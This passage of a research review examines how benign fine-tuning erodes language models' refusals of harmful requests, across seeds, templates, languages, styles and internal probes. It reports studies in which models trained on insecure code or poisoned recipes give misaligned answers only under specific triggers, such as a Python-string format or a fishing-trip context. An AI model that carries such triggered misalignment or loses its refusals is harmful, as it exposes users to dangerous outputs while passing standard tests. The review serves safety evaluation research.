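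In 4 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, some seeds were above the 10-point threshold and others below it. Two of those pairs were Qwen3 14B with Dolly and Qwen3 14B with Code-Alpaca. A firm that had trained Qwen3 14B once on Code-Alpaca and got the 10.1% model would have recorded a rise of 8.7 points and passed a 10-point limit, but another run of the same recipe could have failed by a wide margin.

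Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the worst case. If runs differ only by chance, a fourth run has a one-in-four chance of being worse than the first three, and even after five runs, a sixth has a one-in-six chance of being the worst so far. The gap between the best and worst seed tends to grow with the number of seeds, so the nine-point gap Fraser and colleagues found with five seeds isn't directly comparable with a gap from three.

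### Narrow tasks

The GSM8K and MedQA results are the most relevant for a firm with a single task, and they are mostly reassuring. In 15 of the 16 pairs of model and task-style dataset, compliance stayed within a few points of the original model's. The seeds also agreed closely, with a median gap of about 1 point, against about 7 for the three instruction datasets. Much of that agreement is because the rates were near zero and had little room to differ. The one exception was OLMo 2 13B after GSM8K, where compliance rose from 1.0% to 24.3%, 25.0% and 35.8% across the three seeds. Once refusal was damaged, the seeds spread out as they did after general instruction data.

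Fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca weakened refusal in most models even though the dataset covers only programming, so a narrow subject isn't always safe. The form of the examples may matter more than the subject. Maths and exam questions have one right answer, while an instruction dataset trains a model to do whatever the user asks. If that difference is the reason, a model that sorts tickets into categories is closer to the MedQA case, and a model that writes free-form replies to customers is closer to Code-Alpaca. Cao and colleagues didn't test customer-service data, so this is only a guess.

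Maths problems can also affect models other than OLMo. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, trained Qwen2.5 3B with LoRA on 2,000 GSM8K examples. Each of their five runs used a different seed, which changed both the sample of problems and the adapter's starting values. That makes their test closer to a firm's monthly retraining than one in which the data stay fixed. Refusals on 420 harmful requests fell by a similar amount in each run, from 95.5% to an average of 81.0%, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 1.7 points.

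The model also refused fewer harmless requests, 7.3% instead of 19.8%. The difference between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests therefore shrank by only 2 points. It had become more willing to answer in general, and a firm that looked only at complaints about needless refusals might see this as an improvement.

With the same recipe, Llama 3.2 3B still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K but only 49.6% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger Llama. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also reports that the effect on safety depends on both the model and the dataset, so a firm can't determine the effect from its task alone.

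Heimann and Jacob also show why seeds matter when a firm compares two training recipes. They changed the training loss to give the final answer to a maths problem as much total weight as the reasoning before it. Refusals averaged 85.7% with this version, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, against 81.0% for ordinary training. Judged by the spreads alone, the improvement could easily be luck. But both versions trained on the same problems within each seed, so the researchers could compare them in pairs. The new version refused more in all five pairs, by an average of 4.8 points (*p* ≈ 0.036). If they had trained each version once, on different problems, they could have found no gain or a much larger one.

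An unlucky seed probably doesn't explain why Cao and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on GSM8K disagree with those in *RefusalGuard*, because the model complied with just one of the 288 requests under each of their three seeds. Differences in the training settings, the test requests and the judge are more likely causes.

A firm may also fine-tune the same model for several jobs in turn. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on medical data lowered the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 91.4 to 78.3. Adding legal data lowered it to 61.5, and adding code to 43.6. Each loss was many times larger than the reported spread, which stayed near 2 points. Small losses that look acceptable after one job could therefore add up. However, this is an older model, and its first loss was already much larger than most of those in Cao and colleagues' MedQA runs.

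*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) trained small models on healthcare, finance and legal data with three seeds, then tested them on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models favor true answers over common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of scores between seeds was at most 0.013. This version of the test uses fixed multiple-choice answers, so it can't show whether a generated answer would change from refusal to compliance.

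Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found more disagreement between seeds, but they used harmful training data. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did with only one.

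Those three cases don't prove that the seeds differed, because in each one the result with the other seed shifted in the same direction but missed statistical significance. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's alignment score, on a ten-point scale, was 2.06 points worse after insecure code with one seed and 0.99 points worse with the other. The timing of the damage varied in one of the two consistently affected models. Qwen3 235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other. If refusal behaves similarly, a stopping point that was safe in one run may be too late in the next.

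### Models fine-tuned through a commercial service

A firm that fine-tunes through a provider's interface controls less of the process. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca five times with different seeds, at $17.42 per run. On average, the fine-tuned models were safer than the original, the opposite of what the team had found with open-weight models. The safety scores still varied widely between seeds at both temperature 0 and 0.7.

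The improvement can't be attributed to the training itself, because OpenAI's log showed that it evaluated each new model against its usage policies before making it available, and the company may have added other safeguards during or after training. Partway through the tests, OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the benchmark's ten questions on political persuasion. The researchers dropped those questions and continued with the remaining 430.

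A better average also didn't mean that every answer was better. When the fine-tuned models did comply with requests for hate speech, some wrote threats and sexual insults that the researchers never saw from the original model. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, its misalignment rose on all six of their benchmarks, by as much as 23 points. The provider's safeguards evidently didn't prevent this.

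No one seems to have tested a narrow, harmless fine-tuning job on such a service with several seeds. That test has become harder to run since OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers.

### Do different seeds fail on the same requests?

Compliance rates alone don't show which requests change between seeds. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, one of Cao and colleagues' Llama models complied with 34.4% of requests and another with 59.0%. The two models must differ on at least 24.6% of requests, and could differ on as many as 93.4% if each refused every request the other complied with.

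The best evidence on this comes from safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, made from 25 mixtures of pretraining data with three pretraining seeds each. They put each base model through the same full post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models that were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Each model answered 3,212 adversarial requests 20 times at temperature 1.0, and they used the answers to calculate a non-refusal rate for every request.

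Two models that differed only in the post-training seed had per-request rates that correlated at 0.984 on average, after correcting for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.811 with a different pretraining seed, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed. So the post-training seed had little effect on which requests a model tended to answer.

The post-training seed had more effect on the overall rate. It explained 19% of the variance in that rate across models, compared with 49% for the pretraining data and 32% for the pretraining run. The seed's share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 11% to 37%, but even 11% is more than one might expect from a correlation of 0.984.

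The two results are consistent because shifts that affect every request equally don't change a correlation. Suppose one model answers three requests 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and a second seed raises each figure by 3 points. The correlation is 1, but the overall rate has risen by 3 points. The correlation also compares the seed's effect with the differences between requests, which can range from almost never answered to almost always answered, while the 19% compares it with the much smaller differences between models' average rates. Chang and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 5 points across all the models' average rates. The post-training seed alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points.

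Even a correlation of 0.984 leaves room for individual requests to move. If per-request rates within a model have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two seeds on the same request still has a standard deviation of

30 × √(2 × (1 − 0.984)) ≈ 5 points

beyond any overall shift. A request that one model almost never answers could be answered one time in twenty by the other.

These figures probably understate how much the seed can matter in customer fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues' training data contained many refusals, which pull every run toward the same behavior, while a firm's support tickets contain few or none. Their post-training seed also changed only the order of the examples, whereas a new seed in a LoRA run usually changes the starting values too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of Qwen3 8B and found that the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests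 never differed by more than 2.3 points at the same stage of training. The rate of refusals on harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. Both studies found much smaller seed effects on harmful requests than the 25-point gap in Llama after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

Which requests fail may vary less between seeds, since two fine-tuning runs of one chat model share all of its earlier training. In that case, the model with the higher compliance rate would answer most of the requests the other answers, and some others. The requests a model answered after last month's fine-tuning would then be the first to check after this month's. Cao and colleagues have released their judges' labels, so researchers could test this for benign fine-tuning without training another model.

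## Changing the wording, language or format of the request

The tests so far kept the wording of each request fixed. In practice, people ask for the same thing in different words and languages, and a firm's software adds a system prompt and a chat template (the markers that show the model where each message begins and ends). How far the effect of fine-tuning spreads to other contexts depends on what those contexts share with the training examples. A model fine-tuned on support tickets may have seen only one layout, language and system prompt in that data, so its refusals could weaken in that setting and hold in others, or the reverse.

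The feature that training examples share, and that triggers a behavior, can be trivial. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd habits of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to coincidences in that data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes writes code in response to questions that are merely phrased formally. About 250 other examples correct questions with false premises about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples, or adding questions with true premises, reduced the false denials. Tülu 3's data was for general post-training. A customer's dataset is usually more uniform, so it probably contains more such coincidences.

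### Chat templates and system prompts

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K maths problems with five templates and tested each resulting model with all five, using three seeds. The table covers the three templates that use the model's chat markers and gives the share of 400 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the answer the top harm score.

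| Trained with | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain chat | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

For each template used in testing, the model trained with that same template gave the most harmful answers. Training with the safety prompt made the prompt much less effective, while adding it only after training kept harmful answers near 1%. Lyu and colleagues therefore advised firms to fine-tune without a safety prompt and deploy with one. Adding the prompt lowered the maths accuracy of the model trained on plain chat from 33.4% to 30.0%, still well above the original model's 20.3%.

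The advice has worked on some newer models but not others. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on Dolly and added a safety prompt only at test time. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with harmful requests rose by 11.2 points with the prompt and 41.6 without it. In Gemma 3 12B, it fell by 1.4 points with the prompt and rose by 33.8 without it. But in Qwen2.5 3B, it rose more with the prompt (37.6 points) than without it (29.5).

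Even when a safety prompt works, it may only hide the damage from fine-tuning. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found that system prompts change how willing a model is to refuse more than how well it tells unsafe requests from safe ones. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B a long prompt about supportive refusals and tested it on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar words. The prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and of harmless requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. Neither result involves fine-tuned models. If the same holds for them, a safety prompt raises the margin on most requests without restoring what fine-tuning removed, and the damage returns when someone edits the prompt.

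The chat template used in fine-tuning also affects refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on Dolly with and without their chat templates, then tested them all with the template. Gemma 2 2B originally complied with 16.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it complied with 53.2% if trained with the template and 28.7% if trained without it. Llama and Qwen showed smaller differences in the same direction. On HarmBench, Gemma's difference was in the opposite direction.

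These results alone suggest that training without the template could be an easy way to preserve refusals. The same researchers also trained models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's token probabilities as well as the target answers, and tested them in both formats. The table gives SORRY-Bench compliance.

| Model | Training | Tested with template | Tested without template |
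|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 26.7% | 35.2% |
| | With template | 30.9% | 54.4% |
| | Without template | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 16.0% | 19.9% |
| | With template | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| | Without template | 19.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| | With template | 41.0% | 54.1% |
| | Without template | 34.9% | 57.7% |

The models trained without the template look almost unharmed in the standard test, which uses it, but when tested without it, their compliance is 13 to 21 points above the original model's. Similarity to the training format can't fully explain this, because the models trained with the template also lost more safety when tested without it. Refusals may be more fragile outside the format in which the developer taught them. The HarmBench results are less clear, because the Llama model trained without the template got 17.6 points worse when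 tested with it and 2.1 points better when tested without it.

Users of a hosted chat product usually can't remove the template, but a firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can remove it by accident with one wrong setting.

### Lists, poems and legal documents

Wording affects refusals even before fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues took 2,134 harmful requests and removed style words such as "create a list of". Of 36 chat models, 32 complied more often with the original requests than with the stripped versions. This may be partly because a bare phrase like "chemical warfare agents" doesn't clearly ask for anything.

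Their fine-tuning experiment is better controlled. They retrained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for lists or for poems, then tested it on the harmful requests in several styles. Compliance rose in every style, but it rose most when the test style matched the training style. It made little difference whether the style words came at the start or the end of the request, so the model probably learned something about the style and not just a fixed opening phrase.

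In a larger test, Xiao and colleagues rewrote 10,000 harmless instructions as requests for legal documents, which is closer to what a firm might do. Compliance with harmful requests in the same style rose by 56.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 70.5 in Qwen2.5 3B and 43.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Adding 50 refusal examples written in the legal style prevented the rise in all three models. With refusal examples in ordinary wording, compliance still rose by 9.6, 44.5 and 5.8 points.

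These tests change the kind of answer a user wants. Researchers have studied plain paraphrases less, especially in fine-tuned models. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tested models on 10,000 prompts, grouped by paraphrase, and found that they refuse some versions of a harmless request and accept others. The overall refusal rate can hide this inconsistency.

### Fine-tuning in nine languages

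The broadest study of language is Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,000 harmless English examples modelled on Dolly and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with LoRA in each of the nine languages, using three seeds. Native speakers checked the translations of the SORRY-Bench requests, which the models answered at temperature 0.7. Each model was tested only in English and its own training language, so the results don't show, for example, what Hindi training does to refusals in Spanish.

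The table gives compliance before and after one pass over the data, for the smaller models and the three languages with published percentages.

| Model | Training language | English test | Test in training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same |
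| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

A firm that trained Llama 3.2 1B on Hindi data and tested it only in Hindi would conclude that it had become safer, although its compliance with harmful requests in English had risen by 16 points. Training and testing Gemma 3 4B only in English could also mislead a firm. The model barely changed under those conditions, but after training on Portuguese data it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

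The fourfold figure needs care because most models start from a lower compliance rate outside English. After Portuguese training, Gemma 3 1B's compliance rate rose 3.4-fold in Portuguese and 2.4-fold in English, but both rises were about 42 percentage points. Hawkins and colleagues report that training in another language usually has a larger effect than training in English, but they compare ratios, which exaggerates the difference.

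Compliance with harmful requests fell in some models. Gemma 3 4B generally complied less in English after training in other languages, and Qwen3 0.6B complied less in both tests after training in nearly every language. Hawkins and colleagues describe some models as drifting toward exaggerated refusal, but the evidence is weak. Qwen3 0.6B also fulfilled fewer harmless requests, which could mean that it was over-refusing or, as the researchers suspect, that it had stopped working properly. Llama 3.2 3B complied with more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones after training.

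These runs used strong adapter settings. With gentler ones, Gemma 3 1B's English compliance still rose from 30.2% to 44.1% after English training. The Irish results are the least reliable because 17% of the sampled training translations were wrong. In smaller tests on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, compliance again rose in Llama and fell in Qwen, so the base model seems to matter at least as much as the language.

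### When the request looks like the training data

Standard harmful requests don't look much like maths problems, so Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 that mixed harmful questions into GSM8K-style problems. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost all of them. After training on GSM8K, it answered many, even when the training data included refusal examples that brought harmful answers on ordinary benchmarks close to zero. It answered far fewer when a safety prompt was added at test time but not during training.

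*Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) found that benign task-specific training seldom made Llama-2 7B harmful, and most of Cao and colleagues' results agree. But Cao and colleagues didn't write their harmful requests as maths problems or exam questions, so the low compliance rates may not hold for requests in those formats.

The clearest evidence that a request's format matters comes from models trained on harmful data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from under 2.1%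 to 31.2%.

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A model can therefore pass a standard test and fail a version that differs by one word. However, a firm that trains on clean tickets has no poisoned examples in its data, and these tests count malicious or deceptive answers, not lost refusals.

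A benchmark can also give a falsely good score because it is too similar to the training data. Barmina and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on 7,019 supportive refusals covering suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. The model's compliance with SORRY-Bench requests fell from 17.1% to zero, and averaged at most 0.1% across 19 rewordings under each of three system prompts. They had removed the 37 benchmark requests that also appeared in the training data, but the benchmark and the training data both draw on public safety datasets. On XSTest, the same model refused only 17.0% of unsafe requests, down from 59.0% before fine-tuning. The two benchmarks used different judges, which may explain part of the difference. A firm that ran only SORRY-Bench, even with all its rewordings, would have concluded that the model refused almost every unsafe request.

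### A stable rule or a weak refusal

Suppose a model refuses a request in English and answers it in Hindi. It may follow a stable rule, nearly always refusing the English version and answering the Hindi one. Or its refusal may be weak in both languages, so that any change can flip it. One answer to each version isn't enough to distinguish these cases because, as Larsen found, labels also flip when the wording stays the same.

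Sampling each version repeatedly can distinguish a stable rule from a weak refusal. In 20 answers to each version at temperature 1, a stable rule would produce about 0 compliant answers in English and 20 in Hindi, while a weak refusal might produce about 10 in each. The temperature has to be above 0 because greedy decoding can make a weak refusal look like a firm rule. If translation moves the margin from 0.2 to −0.2, the greedy answer is always a refusal in English and always compliant in Hindi, but at temperature 1 the compliance rates are 45% and 55%.

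Many cases fall in between, and the margin formula gives a way to measure them. If the model complies with versions A and B at rates *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ, the difference between their margins is

mₐ − mᵦ = T × [ln(pᵦ/(1 − pᵦ)) − ln(pₐ/(1 − pₐ))]

At temperature 1, compliance rates of 5% in English and 50% in Hindi mean that the refusal margin is about 2.9 logits lower in Hindi. The language has a real effect, and the Hindi refusal is also weak.

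Three answers per version are too few to establish a stable difference between two trainings. Llama 3.2 1B refused a question about where in London to commit the perfect murder in all three runs after English training, and answered it in all three after Chinese training. Hawkins and colleagues picked this example from a set of 440 requests. If the model had a 50% chance of refusing each request on every run after either training, about 7 of the 440 would show exactly this pattern by chance.

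Testers can also miss a real effect if they sample too few answers. The fishing question got misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, so a tester who asked each version once would usually have seen no difference. Murray and colleagues used a more suitable design to test for misplaced behaviors, including needless refusals. They reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. In most of their tests, the behavior appeared in tens of percent of answers, and rewording the prompt reduced it only slightly.

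The two explanations call for different repairs. If a model reliably answers harmful requests written as tickets, training it on refusal examples in that format is a sensible first attempt, as the legal-document results suggest. If the model has close to a 50/50 chance of refusing in every format, training on examples in one format may not improve refusals in the others.

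## How training on a new task interferes with refusal

A model that answers a harmful request after fine-tuning may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. These problems need different repairs, but the compliance rate is the same for both. Cao and colleagues measured models' internal states to tell the two problems apart.

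### Reading a model's state before it answers

After each layer of a language model, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results to give one score. Cao and colleagues trained a probe for every layer of each original chat model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low. They kept another 288 requests of each kind for testing.

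They then froze the probes and applied them to the 138 fine-tuned models. A frozen probe succeeds only if the hidden state still encodes the distinction in the same way as before, whereas a new probe trained on a fine-tuned model could succeed even if fine-tuning had rearranged the information.

They read the hidden states at two positions. The first is the request's last token, where the hidden state can reflect everything the user asked. The second is the chat template's last token, which comes a few tokens later, after the markers that start the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state at this second position.

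At the request's last token, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests remained in all 138 models. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher at least 99.87% of the time (AUROC of at least 0.9987). This was true even of a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The AUROC can stay near 1 while the two groups of scores move closer together, so Cao and colleagues also measured the separation between them:

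d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of scores within each group

The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained after fine-tuning.

| | Request's last token | Chat template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Models that kept refusal | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Models with weakened refusal | 1.03 | 0.38 |

At the template's last token, the frozen probe's scores for harmful requests drifted toward those for harmless requests, which stayed where they were. With the original cut-off between the groups, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, and it never flagged a harmless request.

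The template probe seems to track a model's tendency to refuse more than it tracks the harm in a request. Cao and colleagues tried both probes on harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models often refuse by mistake. In the original models, the template probe flagged 47% to 83% of them, while the request probe flagged only 1% to 6%. The drop to 0.38 may therefore be the weakened refusal itself, measured just before the answer, rather than a separate cause of it.

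The near-perfect scores at the request's last token depend partly on the test set, because its harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template's last token. They therefore kept less of the separation than the main result suggests, but still kept more at the request's last token than at the template's. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

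### Some harmful requests move much further than others

Fine-tuning shifted the scores of harmful requests by different amounts, so refusals did not all weaken together. Cao and colleagues put the scores on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. In models with weakened refusal, the harmful requests they still refused had a median score of 0.62 at the template's last token, while those they complied with had a median of 0.39.

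The drift was uneven across three requests given to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Alpaca training. The score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The score for a request about stealing personal information went from 0.97 to 0.99, and the model refused. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal.

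The original model's harmfulness scores poorly predicted which requests would get compliance after fine-tuning. In pairs of one request that later got compliance and one that got a refusal, the original model scored the first as less harmful 45% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The fine-tuned model's scores did so 70% to 96% of the time. A firm therefore can't find its most vulnerable requests by probing the model before training.

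Across all 138 models, those whose compliance had risen more kept less separation at the template's last token (a rank correlation of −0.87). The measure is less useful for comparing seeds. It worked for Qwen3 14B after Code-Alpaca, where the seed with 35.8% compliance kept 0.37 of the separation and the other two kept 0.48 and 0.51. But in Llama after Alpaca, the seeds with 34.4% and 59.0% compliance kept almost the same fraction, 0.29 and 0.27.

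The separation measure could still give an early warning. After 25 of the 200 training steps, median separation in the runs that ended with weakened refusal had already fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise. In seven of the eight models, every run that ended with weakened refusal had less separation at that point than every run that didn't. A firm with access to the weights could run this check without generating or judging any answers.

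### Conflicting training examples

One explanation is that a few particular examples cause benign training to move these states. Training changes the weights by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest. A few harmless examples may have gradients that point in nearly the same direction as those of openly harmful examples, so learning from them undoes part of the refusal training. Guo and colleagues attribute this explanation to He and colleagues and to Guan and colleagues, and tested it using a ranking method from each team.

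They ranked Alpaca examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety, picked the 100 with the least conflict, and fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on them. The table compares the share of unsafe answers after this training with the share after training on 100 random examples. Before this training, 6.2% of the released model's answers were unsafe, and the two versions with extra refusal training gave no unsafe answers.

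| Starting model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, He's method | Least conflict, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra refusal examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra refusal examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflicting examples reduced the damage to refusal in five of six comparisons, but more than half the answers were still unsafe in each of the six. A model can therefore lose most of its refusals even when the training data contains no conflicting examples.

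Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ran the reverse test, choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients best matched harmful data. A judge scored answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Retraining all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on the chosen examples gave an average score of 3.70, against 1.76 for 100 random examples. With LoRA, the chosen examples did no more damage than random ones (1.18 against 1.31). A firm that uses LoRA may therefore gain little from filtering its data this way, although in Qwen3 1.7B the chosen examples did more damage than random ones under both methods.

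If conflicting examples were the main cause, having only a few of them in the data would lead to a partial loss of refusal. A firm that retrains every month on new tickets could occasionally get a batch with unusually many conflicting examples. Two runs on the same tickets should differ less, even with different seeds. Heimann and Jacob drew new maths problems for each seed and still found a spread of only 1.7 points, but maths problems may contain few conflicting examples.

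### Curvature that steers training toward refusal

Springer and colleagues argue that training on an unrelated task can interfere with refusal because training may start in a safe direction but then curve toward directions that affect refusal. Without this curving, training should almost always miss those directions, because refusal seems to depend strongly on only a few directions in the space of all weights. If *d* of *n* directions matter, a random step of length 1 has an average squared length of only *d/n* along them. With 1,000 sensitive directions in a model of 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million.

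They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix *F*, which describes how quickly the model's answer probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. Let θ* be the chat model's weights, *g* the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and *P* the projection onto the *d* most sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition holds if three things are true:

- Low-rank sensitivity. Each of the *d* directions has a sensitivity of at least λ, and all the others together add up to at most a small number ε.
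- Initial orthogonality. The starting gradient almost misses the sensitive directions: ‖P g(θ*)‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling. The fine-tuning loss bends the path into them: ‖F^½ P ∇g(θ*) g(θ*)‖ ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −t g(θ*) + (t²/2) ∇g(θ*) g(θ*) + smaller terms

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The second term grows with t², so the weights drift into those directions by about γt²/2, measured in units that account for sensitivity. The harm to refusal is roughly half the square of this drift, so it grows with t⁴. Springer and colleagues write this law as a lower bound of order λγ²t⁴. If the law holds, doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16.

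The law requires strong assumptions. The chat model must start with exactly the ideal distribution of answers, although Springer and colleagues argue that a weaker condition is enough. The loss must be smooth, and the weights must follow its gradient continuously, whereas real training updates them in separate steps on random batches. The law covers only the earliest part of training.

The argument also has a gap. The theorem that converts drift into damage allows an error that grows with the cube of the distance moved. Early in training this distance is proportional to *t*, so the error could grow as t³, which is larger than the law's t⁴ when *t* is small. The law therefore holds only if the error is smaller than the theorem guarantees.

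Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they didn't test the fourth power or measure γ, which they think requires too much computation. They instead tested a simpler overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights in the sensitive directions. The score mostly distinguished harmful datasets from benign ones when they retrained all the weights, but they found no clear link between the score and harmfulness when they used LoRA. Computing the score requires the weights from a finished run, although they present it as an advance warning, and a firm that has those weights can test the model's answers directly.

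In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusal, doubling the training from 25 to 50 steps doubled the median rise in compliance, from 9 points to 18. A fourth-power law would have multiplied it by 16. This doesn't refute the law, which concerns the probabilities of ideal answers and may stop applying before step 25.

Llama 3.2 3B became no more harmful in two of Springer and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, although they say that all fine-tuning made their models more harmful and also call the loss of safety inevitable under their condition. Its harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either 100 GSM8K problems or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries that is perhaps the closest of their datasets to support tickets. Qwen3 1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 2.07 after training on SAMSum and to 3.63 after training on GSM8K.

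The theory describes a smooth path with no random choices, so it doesn't predict how much seeds will differ. It does suggest that small differences between seeds could grow. If one seed's path bent 20% more sharply than another's, the law would predict 44% more damage for it. These experiments didn't measure how much γ varies between seeds.

### Late layers that turn recognition into refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that a model's hidden states already represent a request as harmful, and that refusal training mostly teaches the last layers to map that representation to a refusal. On their account, benign fine-tuning disrupts the mapping but leaves the representation largely intact. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless requests can still be distinguished at the request's last token after fine-tuning.

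The first piece of evidence is also a measurement of sensitivity. After retraining on 100 Alpaca examples, refusal became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one part of the last layer's MLP, which processes each token separately. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the ability to answer those questions became only about 1.2 times as sensitive.

They then converted the hidden state after each layer into logits, as if the model had to answer at that point. After fine-tuning, the logits for refusal tokens still rose through the later layers, but those for compliance tokens rose earlier and ended higher. Part of the model's computation still favored refusal, but the part that favored compliance had a larger effect on the output.

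Guo and colleagues next copied hidden states between the two models. Replacing the fine-tuned model's hidden state after the last layer with the original's restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and they conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change. However, a model computes its logits almost directly from that state, so copying it should restore nearly all of the margin regardless of which layer caused the change. Their finding that copying had less effect at earlier layers is more informative about where the change began.

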